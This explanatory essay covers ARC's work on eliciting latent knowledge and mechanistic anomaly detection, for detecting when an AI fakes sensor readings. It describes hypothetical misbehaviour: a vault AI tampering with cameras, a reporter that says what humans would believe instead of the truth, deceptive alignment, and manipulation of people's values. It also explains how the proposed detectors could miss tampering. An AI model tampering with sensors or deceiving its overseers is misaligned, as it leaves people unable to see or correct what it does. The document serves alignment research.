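# Narrow Elicitation of Latent Knowledge and Mechanistic Anomaly Detection

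## What is narrow elicitation of latent knowledge, and why might it be enough?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its internal computation depends on but its ordinary outputs do not state. These facts are its latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend.

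### The SmartVault and its two reporters

The running example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with a camera and many actuators. The owner cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. People rate the predictions by how good they look. A planner then searches many action sequences for one whose prediction would earn a high rating, and the vault carries out that sequence.

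But people are rating pictures, which can be false. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal can produce the same forecast, and the same rating, as a plan that ends with a fake diamond or a doctored camera. Making the sensors show a good outcome that has not happened is called sensor tampering. But if the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because a robber will interfere with the camera, its computation must take that interference into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

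People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge, for instance those in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would do well on such cases:

- The direct translator puts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
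- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Both reporters give the same answers where people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss there and the data do not determine which one training will find. The human simulator scores better where people make mistakes, because it copies those mistakes. Once the planner finds a trick that no person could spot, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

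Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this worry as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model training with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables affect which others and what an agent can observe when it makes a decision. They count an answer as honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other inputs, a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may still produce a simulator. In their example, a model trained on an engineer's correct labels for code may learn to predict either whether the code works or how the engineer would label it. These predictions differ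 only when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The paper's title overstates this second theorem, which concerns what may happen under methods that depend only on behaviour. The theorem doesn't rule out regularisers, which are extra terms in the training objective that would favour the direct translator by, for example, penalising slow computation. Christiano and colleagues spend much of their report on regularisers. None worked in the worst case, though Christiano put the chance that some worst-case solution exists at about 50%. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This removes the mismatch between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which ARC described as the core difficulty when it announced the 2021 report.

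### What a narrow reporter has to tell apart

There is no reliable way to train a direct translator, so it matters how much one would have to do. An ambitious reporter would explain everything important that the AI knows, if necessary in concepts that people do not yet have. In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues propose a more modest goal, "narrow" elicitation, and explain why it might be enough. Narrow elicitation means getting true answers only to questions that people already understand, and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened. A narrow reporter can leave out events beyond human understanding, even important ones, if people have no way to ask about them.

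The questions that matter most to the authors are about causes. Suppose that a powerful AI has been running things for a while and the cameras show people who look safe. The expected story is that the AI met people's needs, they went on living normal lives, and working sensors recorded it. Other histories would leave the same footage:

- the data do not come from the camera at all;
- the camera works but points at a moving picture of a person;
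- the figures on screen are automata, or actors whom someone has trained to look happy;
- the original people are there, and tiny computers control some of their neurons.

Each of these takes extra work by somebody. A video could show almost anything, and it shows a person having an ordinary day only because someone made it look right. The reporter has to distinguish the expected history from every alternative, but it does not have to identify which alternative is true or explain how it came about. "It happened by chance" is an acceptable answer, where chance covers whatever the person's own picture of the world leaves out. An overseer who is told that people look safe "by chance" knows enough to reject the plan.

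In the comments on ARC's announcement on the forum LessWrong, Ajeya Cotra added that humans don't need to be able to understand how a theft was carried out, as long as they can understand its outcome. A robber might use technology that nobody could explain to the owner in the time available, but the owner would still understand what it means for the diamond to be gone. Christiano followed up the report on 25 November 2022 with ARC's post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which recasts the vault problem as a test of whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

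The appendix uses a series of cases to mark the boundary of narrow elicitation. In one, Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and Bob says 7. Nobody expects an explanation beyond randomness. Suppose that tiny machines in Bob's brain made him say 7 by altering the electrical field at a neuron. The reporter may still answer "randomness", because Alice's ignorance of the machines is like her ignorance of the chemistry of neurons. In another case, Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". Here she does have an explanation, which is that Bob knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. Her explanation corresponds to a real mechanism of recall in his brain, even if she has no idea how recall works. If someone has hollowed out that part of the brain and a machine computes "Paris" and moves his neurons to say it, then it is plainly false that Bob gave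 that answer because he learned it in school. The machines are equally strange in both cases, but they contradict Alice's beliefs about the cause only in the second.

The other case concerns an AI that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no chairs in it. A person asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. The AI ought to say yes, since "the same chair" is how she explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If someone replaced the chair with a lookalike at 7:05, it would be false to say that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it, because the new chair looks the same only because someone chose it for its looks. If someone instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time over that minute, it would be debatable whether it is the same chair, but still false to say that nothing has happened to it. It is therefore more useful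 to ask why the chair looks the same, since that question has a clear answer even when it is unclear whether the chair is the same one.

The same approach applies to a strawberry on a plate. If an AI assembled it from atoms, people may disagree about whether it counts as a strawberry. They can instead ask where it came from, then where its parent plant came from, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The approach is harder to apply when the human theory is wrong. For people who think that miasma causes flu, a reporter should probably say "miasma" when flu spreads at a party, but not when a poisoner has made the guests sick. Christiano and colleagues regard such cases as fuzzy and would not reject a training method because of them.

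All this assumes that we can tell what a predictor "knows". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives no formal definition and uses a checklist instead. The question must concern something real whose effects people roughly understand, the predictor must understand how people use the words, and some feature of its computation must track the thing in question and lower its loss by doing so. Whether the predictor knows the answer is ultimately a matter of human judgment. The paper considers this unsatisfying but workable, because every training method it examined failed in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the predictor knew better.

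Two commenters on LessWrong doubted that the problem could rely so heavily on the word "unambiguous". Ramana Kumar questioned whether one can separate ambiguity about the diamond from ambiguity about what any set of observations would show. The reply from ARC's side was to imagine a toy universe in which it is clear from outside whether the diamond stayed, though nobody inside could take any action that would reveal it. That seems right, but Charlie Steiner's objection is harder to answer. What makes a diamond "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about diamonds, and strong optimisation, such as the planner's, will tend to find the cases where those details matter. The appendix contains the start of a reply, which is that in a world that is going well, nobody has to wonder whether people are alive and healthy, so a borderline case is already a sign that something has gone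 wrong. This reply works only if the reporter marks borderline cases as abnormal.

### From safe tomorrows to a goal for the AI

A reporter like this cannot answer questions such as "How good are the consequences of this action?" To judge the far future, people might need ideas they do not have, for example about whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues propose deferring such questions through what they call indirect normativity, which defines a goal by pointing to a process that would work it out. The AI keeps people safe, preserves their options, and lets them grow wiser, and their later selves decide what they want. In its simplest form, which assumes a deterministic world, the process works as follows.

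1. A person uses the reporter to compare possible versions of herself a day from now, say one for whom the AI locked the door and one for whom it did not. She looks only at what happened to each of them. If one missed a meal and the other ate, she will lean towards the one who ate.
2. From all the people in all the futures that the AI is considering, she picks the one whose decisions she would most trust. Usually this is a near-future self. It may be someone else, if she is about to die or thinks another person wiser. Call this first delegate H₁.
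3. H₁ chooses H₂ in the same way, H₂ chooses H₃, and so on for a long time. Since H₁ does not exist yet, the AI has to predict what H₁ would say.
4. The last delegate has had time to understand what is at stake in the far future. The AI takes the action that it predicts this delegate would like best.

The questions at each link are mundane ones about food, injury and whether a person really is as she appears, all of which narrow elicitation covers. Mark Xu gave a further reason in the LessWrong discussion. The world may grow strange faster than people can follow, and narrow answers would give AI systems an incentive to keep people's immediate surroundings understandable while those people deliberate. Because the real world contains chance, each person would have to choose a probability distribution over delegates. The authors leave for later the question of how to combine the views of the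 many possible people in a distribution.

They list four assumptions that the scheme needs:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while the AI pursues complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People can accept a future in which AI systems see to the basics and otherwise wait for later generations to work out what is good, and seeing to the basics does not get in the way of acquiring resources.
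- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people involved are basically reasonable and can do basic reasoning about their situation.

The first two are claims about how the world works, and even a perfect reporter would not help make them true. If safety took a lot of resources, an AI that devoted them to it could fall behind a rival that did not, leaving the later selves with less influence.

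Small errors could also build up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues accept this, but reply that even without AI, people make choices each day that shape who decides tomorrow. They do not expect an AI to predict in detail what people far in the future will think, only that those people would be unhappy to find themselves powerless. Wei Dai, who had criticised a version of the idea that Christiano put forward in 2012, asked how an AI could answer questions about delegates in futures that it considers very unlikely. Christiano replied that the delegates should be very similar to the people who will actually exist, ideally indistinguishable from them, and that each should mostly judge their own future. This makes the predictions easier, but it also means the scheme depends on the world changing slowly enough for each delegate to recognise the next.

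Even a flawless chain would only provide a goal to train an AI towards. The AI might still behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later (deceptive alignment). The report acknowledges this problem and expresses the hope that techniques good enough to solve ELK would also apply to it.

### Manipulation that nobody would notice

A person who looks at herself 24 hours from now can tell that she has eaten and that nobody has shot her. She may not be able to tell that a clever talker has persuaded her of a position she would never have endorsed, or that she has caught a virus that will slowly change her values. Narrow elicitation cannot help her, because it separates the causes she understands from everything else, and skilled manipulation falls into "everything else" along with ordinary noise, as the machines behind Bob's 7 did. This is a serious problem for the delegation scheme,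 because each delegate passes on whatever values the earlier ones picked up.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a person watching a ten-second advertisement, chosen for him by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. He can review his deliberation and find nothing wrong with it. An AI that takes its goals from his considered conclusions would count this as a success and have no reason to warn him about the advertisement.

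One remedy would be a more ambitious reporter that could say whether something the viewer would disapprove of had influenced his decision. The authors doubt that their methods can produce one. They rely instead on such manipulation being rare by default, because it happens only when somebody selects actions very carefully. Before watching an advertisement, the viewer has no strong preference among the many he might see, and would be about equally willing to delegate to any of the people he might become after watching one. Nearly all of those possible people think that a future full of paperclips is bad, but the one who saw the marketer's choice disagrees. If the AI goes by the average over futures that looked equally good to the viewer in advance, the marketer's work has little effect, and nobody needs to know how the advertisement worked or even that there was any manipulation. To address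 the AI's own incentive to make people easy to please, the authors would have each future judged by people other than those living in it.

Averaging has drawbacks. Wei Dai asked why it would not filter out a friend's good arguments along with the marketer's bad ones, and Christiano agreed that it would. It removes any outside influence that significantly changes a person's values, unless the person specifically wanted that influence. People who cannot tell a helpful friend from a manipulative one would need other protection, such as reflecting apart from others until they are wiser, or dealing only with people they trust. The report describes a second problem. Suppose that people stay sane only in air of roughly the present composition, and slowly go mad in most other atmospheres. Averaging over many possible atmospheres would then make madness look like the normal result of reflection. The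 proposed fix is to override the average when one situation is clearly closest to the conditions in which humans have always lived, which requires the AI to make a further judgement.

The method also needs answers about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Those are fairly easy to get when the AI chooses its own actions by comparing many options, since it has already predicted where each one leads. It is harder to know which other advertisements the marketer might have run, because the AI has to reason about another agent who is weighing alternatives, and it may be able to do that only roughly. If two manipulators want the same thing, changing what one of them does would not change the viewer's preferences, because the other would still succeed. Christiano suggested varying everyone's decisions at once, but he did not know whether that was realistic. He and his co-authors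 think it fairly plausible that these counterfactual questions will remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow elicitation. Their argument that narrow elicitation is enough therefore depends on counterfactual answers that a narrow reporter, as they define it, does not have to give.

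## How would mechanistic anomaly detection tell a normal cause from an abnormal one?

A narrow reporter has to indicate whether a picture of a safe diamond has its expected cause. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is meant to determine this by examining the predictor's computation, without training a reporter to be truthful. In November 2022, ARC proposed explaining why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond on a trusted set of cases, where people believe tampering is absent or very rare. The overseer then tests whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in a new case.

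The explanation has to be mechanistic, meaning it accounts for the model's behaviour in terms of its weights and the distribution of its inputs. "It predicts diamonds because we trained it to match reality" does not qualify, because the weights determine what the model does, whatever training produced them. ARC had no general way to find mechanistic explanations when it made the proposal, but we will assume for now that researchers can.

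### The normal reason for a picture

A diamond usually looks the same from one video frame to the next because the camera picks up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the atoms in front of the camera are different. If the robber tampers with the camera instead, the explanation fails because the camera no longer receives that light.

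ARC argues that even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom would fail the test. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them. The robbery was an enormous disturbance, and it left the arrangement unchanged only because someone engineered it to.

The general version of the problem starts with a function *f*, which combines the AI model with some property of its output. In the vault, *f*(*x*) might be 1 if the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond for input *x*, and 0 if it does not. On the trusted set *D*, the value of *f* varies around its mean, E[*f*]. Given a new input *x*\*, MAD asks how much of the difference

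*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on *D*, and how much comes from new ones.

MAD looks for cases that the model handles in an unusual way, even if the inputs look ordinary, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who developed MAD with Christiano, illustrated the ordinary kind with a factory that measures each widget it makes and rejects any that lies several standard deviations from the average. An unusual input need not be an anomaly for MAD, because the model may handle it in the usual way. For example, a model that learned to add in training may use the same procedure to add larger numbers than it has ever seen.

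### Scoring a case by the least that explains it

A large model probably has many mechanisms that make the diamond look safe, and tampering may be one of them, with some small probability even on a carefully prepared trusted set. The full explanation would then include tampering, and nothing would label it as bad. ARC's algorithm deals with this by assuming the worst:

1. Find an explanation π of the behaviour on *D*, which here is that the predictor often forecasts a safe-looking diamond.
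2. Choose a number ε larger than the total probability of tampering and other bad causes on *D*.
3. Consider the sub-explanations of π, each of which keeps some of its mechanisms and leaves out the others. Retain every sub-explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on *D*. Any of these might be the complete set of good causes.
4. For a new input on which the diamond looks safe, work out how much of that appearance each retained sub-explanation accounts for. The lowest figure is the score.

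In symbols, with π′ standing for a sub-explanation:

score(*x*\*) = min { share of the effect on *x*\* that π′ explains : π′ ⊆ π and π′ explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on *D* }

A low score means that one can ignore whatever makes the diamond look safe in this case and still explain almost everything on the trusted set, so the planner should avoid the plan.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the diamond can look safe for three separate reasons, exactly one of which applies in each case, and ε = 0.001. A sub-explanation must then cover at least 99.9% of the trusted cases.

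| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of *D*, version A | Score | Share of *D*, version B | Score | Share of *D*, version C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9994 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| The vault stopped a thief | 0.0999 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.098 | 1 |
| Someone tampered with the sensors | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.002 | 1 |

In version A, a sub-explanation that leaves out tampering still covers 0.9999 of the cases, so tampering scores 0. One that leaves out the stopped thieves would cover only 0.9001, which is too little for it to be retained. Every retained sub-explanation therefore includes them, and a stopped thief scores 1. In version B, thefts are rare, and "nobody tried" alone covers 0.9994 of the cases. A stopped thief now scores 0 as well, which is a false alarm. In version C, people have overestimated how clean their trusted set is. Tampering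 is more common than ε, so every retained sub-explanation includes it and the algorithm passes it as normal.

A smaller ε would fix version B. With ε = 0.0003, a sub-explanation has to cover 0.9997 of the cases, which it can do if it leaves out tampering but not if it leaves out the stopped thieves. ARC recommends this remedy, but it requires people to be sure that tampering is rarer than the smaller ε. In ARC's more extreme example, ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the diamond looking the same, so a sub-explanation can leave out any single kind, just as it can leave out tampering. The other remedy is to ask the AI for plans that rely on the various mechanisms about as often as the trusted cases do.

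Taking the minimum also answers part of an objection Ramana Kumar raised in the comments on ARC's post. He worried that the predictor's version of object permanence might differ subtly from ours, so that an explanation built on it would cover a new case even though the diamond was gone. Christiano replied that an explanation covering both the trusted cases and the bad one does no harm, as long as another covers the trusted cases alone. He could not think of a concrete case without such an explanation, and asked for one.

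### Why the parts must not be too fine

The algorithm would be useless if a sub-explanation could pick out individual cases, a difficulty Christiano described in *Finding gliders in the game of life* (December 2022). In the vault example, the new case will have some detail that is rare on the trusted set, such as the exact pattern of dust on the floor. An explanation could then split "nobody tried to steal the diamond" into two mechanisms, one for cases with that dust pattern and one for cases without it. Dropping the first mechanism would barely weaken the explanation on *D* but would leave the new case unexplained. Every case has some rare detail, so every case would score 0.

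So the permitted parts have to resemble the terms of a sum, each contributing something of its own. Christiano hoped to ensure this in one of two ways. The first is to say that the argument that an undisturbed diamond stays put might still cover a case with that dust, as long as the argument never uses the dust's absence. The second is to start with a single explanation that doesn't mention dust, and allow only sub-explanations made from its parts. Both depend on a precise account of what an explanation is, and Christiano didn't work out either one in the post.

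### False alarms on novel actions

False alarms should be manageable as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. Xu told Filan that with a million trusted cases, a mechanism absent from all of them should appear in roughly one new case in a million. People can inspect that case, add the mechanism to a list of accepted ones if it is harmless, and retrain.

This method has trouble when the world changes in ways the trusted cases don't cover. If nobody attempted a theft in any trusted case, the share for stopped thieves is zero, and no choice of ε will keep a stopped theft from being flagged. A clever defence against the first thief then looks as abnormal as tampering. A commenter called Vaniver thought this was the typical case in which people would want a powerful AI's help. For example, if someone asks for a cure for an untreatable cancer, there are no earlier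 cures to compare it with.

Christiano replied under ARC's post that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but need not stay healthy for the normal reason. Xu described the aim similarly. In Filan's example, the devil appears and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess, which it has never had to do before. This is surely a new mechanism for keeping a diamond, but the diamond would still appear on camera in the old way, by being there and reflecting light. The test should ignore how the diamond was kept safe and examine only the path from the safe diamond to the picture.

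One camera is not enough to separate these. The "normal reason" for its picture covers the whole chain of causes, including the absence of thieves, and nothing marks the point in the chain at which the diamond is safe. ARC therefore proposed adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the latest point at which the causal histories of the two readings meet. Both histories pass through "the diamond is safe" if nobody comes or if the AI fights off a thief, but not if a robber fakes each reading.

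### How two sensors would separate defence from tampering

Xu gave Filan a numerical example of the normal link between the sensors. Suppose half of the trusted cases contain a diamond, and each sensor reports a diamond half of the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report a diamond in 25% of cases. But both report one in 50% of cases, because a real diamond sets off both.

The revised algorithm still keeps only sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the joint reading on *D*, but they must now also explain each reading separately on the new case. Among these, it looks for the one that explains the least of the joint reading on that case.

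Xu illustrated this with a predictor that takes the positions of five levers. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops a robber. The fourth makes the camera report a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale report one. Each pull costs a dollar, so a planner that considers only the readings and the cost will choose the fourth and fifth levers, a plan the algorithm should reject. A sub-explanation can include the effect of each lever on its own sensor while assuming that the two sensors never go wrong together. That assumption barely weakens the explanation on the trusted set, where simultaneous faults are very rare. In the new case, the sub-explanation accounts for each reading separately but not for the two occurring together.

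There is no such gap for the wall. To explain either sensor's reading on the new case, a sub-explanation has to include the fact that the wall kept the diamond safe. To explain the trusted set, it has to include the fact that a safe diamond makes both sensors report 1. Together, these facts explain why both sensors report 1 on the new case, so the plan passes even though nobody had built a wall before.

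Filan objected that a very capable AI that wants both sensors to show a diamond will generally succeed, so "the AI wanted it" seems to be a single cause of both readings. Xu answered that wanting is not enough of a mechanism. The explanation has to include what the AI physically did, and it had to do something to each sensor. He also said he found this area confusing. His answer works only if explanations must be given in physical detail, and the proposal does not yet have a rule requiring this.

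New sensors raise a smaller problem. If someone adds a sixth camera to a vault that had five, the normal reason still concerns only the original five, and the AI will ignore the sixth when it chooses actions. People would need to collect a new trusted set that includes the sixth camera. Xu thought this could work if upgrades are gradual, so that people can use the old cameras to check the cases in the new set.

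ARC had made the two-sensor method a low priority by the time it published the proposal, because the details depend on how explanations turn out to work. Xu thought ARC would most likely get nothing from MAD. If MAD did succeed on cases like the trusted ones, he thought it would probably succeed on novel ones too.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

Christiano's glider post works through the same ideas in the Game of Life, a world simple enough to calculate. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes by fixed rules at every time step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, moves one square diagonally every four steps. Scientists who do not know the rules watch two sensors, A and B, placed 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of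 time steps. The scientists observe this pattern on 0.01% of time steps, a hundred times as often, and suspect that something travels from A to B.

The scientists train a model that reproduces the readings. Suppose the model internally fills a grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and runs the rules for 1,000 steps. An argument that treats every cell as independent predicts no link between the sensors. A better argument is that the five cells of a glider have about a 0.004% chance of appearing at the right place at the start, that nothing is likely to get in their way, and that the glider then crosses A and, 100 steps later, B. This predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of time steps, which is still too low but much closer. To test a particular firing of A and B, the scientists check whether a glider appeared and whether its path was clear, though they never need to understand what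 a glider is.

An acorn, a small pattern that spreads as it grows, might also occasionally set off both sensors. Suppose that gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for the other 0.01%, and that the scientists require an explanation to cover at least 99.9% of it. They can leave acorns out of the explanation, so the algorithm flags any firing that an acorn caused. Pure coincidence adds nothing to the correlation, so the explanation doesn't need to cover it either.

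A glider gun, a pattern that emits one glider after another, produces the false alarm. Its gliders are real, but the explanation includes gliders forming at random at the start, and the gun's gliders did not form that way. Here the scientists would look for the latest common cause of the two firings, which is the glider's passage through A with a clear path ahead. Christiano hoped that this would let through gliders from a gun, and also a glider with a machine clearing debris ahead of it. It would still reject a pair of gliders that hit the two sensors separately, and a glider that breaks up on the way, even if a new one forms nearby and continues to B. He was unsure whether the method would work, partly because it is hard to say what a correlation means in a single case.

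The post then applies the method to strawberries. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should pass, given a solution to the glider-gun problem. An atom-for-atom copy fails, because the copying machine explains why its redness, seeds and flavour go together. A berry from a plant grown from a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome also fails. Christiano first thought the verdict on the atomic copy was a fault, then decided it was right, because an AI asked to move him across a room should not kill him and build a duplicate on the other side. That is a good reason to be strict about people, but the same strictness rejects strawberries that most people would happily eat.

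### Nanobots, and plans with parts removed

After a little over a year at ARC, David Matolcsi set out his doubts in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. In one, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to seize the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. No trusted example involved nanobots, and Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would classify this defense as normal and tampering as abnormal. His former colleagues agreed that such events would cause false alarms if the method relied on trusted examples alone, but they expected this only for outlandish events. He expected an alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He says the disagreement may not mean much while nobody has an algorithm to try.

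By then, as he describes it, ARC's answer had become a proposal that relies on tampering being fragile, which he regards as a descendant of the two-sensor idea. If the AI carries out only half the steps of an honest plan to guard the diamond, the thief may get it, but the cameras will agree that it is gone. If the AI carries out only half the steps of a plan to doctor two cameras, one may show a diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. The overseer would therefore use the predictor to check what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan. If the cameras would disagree for any part, the plan involves tampering.

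Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but has four doubts about it. The most basic is that nobody at ARC had worked out how to do it with explanations. Deleting pieces of a plan at random or adding noise to a model's activations doesn't require an explanation, and he supports experiments of that kind, but he could not see what ARC's explanations would add.

He also points out that the number of possible parts grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a 50-step plan has about 10¹⁵ subsets. This worries him less, because an efficient search might find the revealing ones.

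Matolcsi's third doubt concerns an AI that hires people to do the tampering, or builds another AI for it. Half of a hiring plan tends to produce either a complete job or none, so the cameras agree. ARC's side would respond by deleting parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will doctor the second camera", instead of parts of the plan. But Matolcsi has no idea whether the picture would become inconsistent if someone deleted "gravity is constant" from the explanation of why an honest defence worked. The 2022 algorithm suggests a partial answer. A sub-explanation without gravity could hardly account for 1 − ε of the trusted cases, so the algorithm would never consider it, but this does not help with facts that matter only to the new defence. The hired tamperers also bring back Filan's question, because the explanation has to include what they will do to each camera, not just the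 AI's goal.

The last doubt is about a robber who attacks the cameras as well as the diamond. An honest AI defends all of them. Removing half of its actions would let the robber reach some cameras but not others, producing the inconsistent picture that is supposed to reveal a dishonest plan. The alarm would therefore go off during a serious attack, when the vault most needed its guard. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote. Matolcsi was more troubled that nobody knew what any of these algorithms would look like. ARC has since published an overview by one of its researchers, who writes that much of what ARC now considers central does not appear in Matolcsi's posts.

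## Can the explanations be found, and can different causes always be told apart?

The scoring algorithm starts from a mechanistic explanation of the predictor's behaviour, which someone has to find in a model with billions of weights. Even with a good explanation, the method fails if no efficient test can distinguish the computation behind a genuine picture from that behind a faked one. ARC has treated both problems as open since 2022, and its recent work concentrates on finding explanations.

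### Estimates that a new argument can change

ARC wanted a kind of explanation weaker than proof, because proofs about large neural networks are mostly out of reach. When mathematicians estimate something, they often treat two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think they are related, and then revise the estimate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) builds on this habit and calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument.

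For example, we can estimate how often *n* and *n* + 2 are both prime when *n* is near one million. About one number in 14 is prime there, so if the two were independent, both would be prime about 1 time in 196. But *n* and *n* + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to 1 in 98. Only a third of the values of *n* leave both numbers indivisible by 3, compared with 4/9 under independence, so the estimate drops to about 1 in 131. Each revision uses a fact about divisibility, without counting any pairs of primes.

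ARC hoped to treat a model in the same way. A heuristic estimator would take the model's weights and an explanation made of such facts, and estimate, for example, how often the model forecasts a safe diamond. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any estimator can accept all the arguments that seem valid without accepting spurious ones. They describe one simple version, which is inadequate. Later work proposed conditions a good estimator should meet. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explores whether estimates can add up consistently and respect proofs, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

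All this assumes that an explanation exists. ARC relies on the no-coincidence principle, the idea that every surprising mathematical fact has a structural reason. Christiano's evidence is that mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising calculations eventually.

### Why the search was the main risk

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three steps: defining explanations formally, finding them for important behaviours, and checking whether a new case fits. ARC had some intuition about why the first and third steps should be possible, and expected significant progress within six months. It had no comparable intuition about finding explanations, so it called this step the main technical risk.

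The search for explanations overlaps with mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. As a simplified example, suppose one neuron in the predictor represents whether a person is in front of the camera. Finding that neuron would be most of the work of explaining why the model predicts faces, and the neuron would also distinguish real people from a doctored feed. A real model will represent this in a more complicated way, but finding the representation is much the same task. ARC's aim is easier in one respect, because its explanations can be as long as the model and incomprehensible to humans.

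If an explanation needs no more numbers than the model has weights, a random search should find it about as fast as it finds the model. If the search instead improves the model through small changes, each one should require only a comparably small change to the explanation. This argument fails for the Game of Life, whose rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, because a correlation between two sensors might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC replies that a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it often arises by chance in the simulation. A search that uses as much computing power to look for patterns as the model uses to simulate cells should therefore find it too.

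That reply works for gliders, but nobody has shown that it works for neural networks. In 2022 ARC had neither a strong argument that the search is always feasible nor a convincing counterexample. It also anticipated the objection that it had merely moved the whole difficulty of alignment into "finding explanations". Its best answer was that a formal definition would turn a vague philosophical problem into a search with a measurable objective, which would be progress even if the search proved too hard.

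### A test that some composite numbers pass

Even if the search succeeds, two causes might be impossible to separate on a given input. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat primality test. To test *n*, one picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Nearly all composite numbers fail for most choices of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice.

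The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A number *n* passes for every *a* if no prime divides it twice and if, for each prime *p* that divides it, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1. A prime meets this condition because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 meets it despite having smaller prime factors, because the values of *p* − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

People who know only this test might come up with the idea of a prime to explain why some numbers pass. Suppose they ask an AI for a large number that passes and also has some further property. If that property is rare among primes and common among composites, they may well get a Carmichael number. Similarly, a predictor might forecast happy faces both when people are happy and when someone has faked the feed, with no efficient way to tell which. A planner that searches for happy faces would then end up with fakes once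 real happiness became harder to achieve. Christiano finds this situation extremely weird because the AI would in some sense not know that it was tampering, though it could still disempower people competently.

The Rabin–Miller test improves on the Fermat test by checking the intermediate steps of its calculation. With *a* = 2 and *n* = 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, while 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 that is neither 1 nor −1, which cannot happen with a prime. Because better tests like this exist, primality is not a true counterexample. But there is no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger one automatically, and mathematicians had no robust test until the 1970s, so a training process could also get stuck at the Fermat test.

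In 2022 Christiano estimated a chance of about 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms can be distinguished" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. He had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient test can separate. He didn't find this very reassuring, because a claim about every possible circuit would have consequences in many areas of mathematics, and because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" well enough to search properly for counterexamples. He also knew of calculations that show a structure exists without producing it, such as a determinant that shows a way of pairing things up exists without giving the pairs.

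### If no efficient test exists

The lack of an efficient test would also hinder other approaches to alignment. The reporter from the 2021 report could not learn to answer truthfully even with perfect labels, because training would have no such test to find. Researchers who understood how the model works would still have no test to run on a new plan. ARC finds that debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, faces the same obstacle if the best plans come from an opaque predictor. Debate might fail less severely, by producing systems that cannot compete with less careful ones. Christiano also acknowledged that people might manage these problems for a long time, possibly even with fairly superhuman systems.

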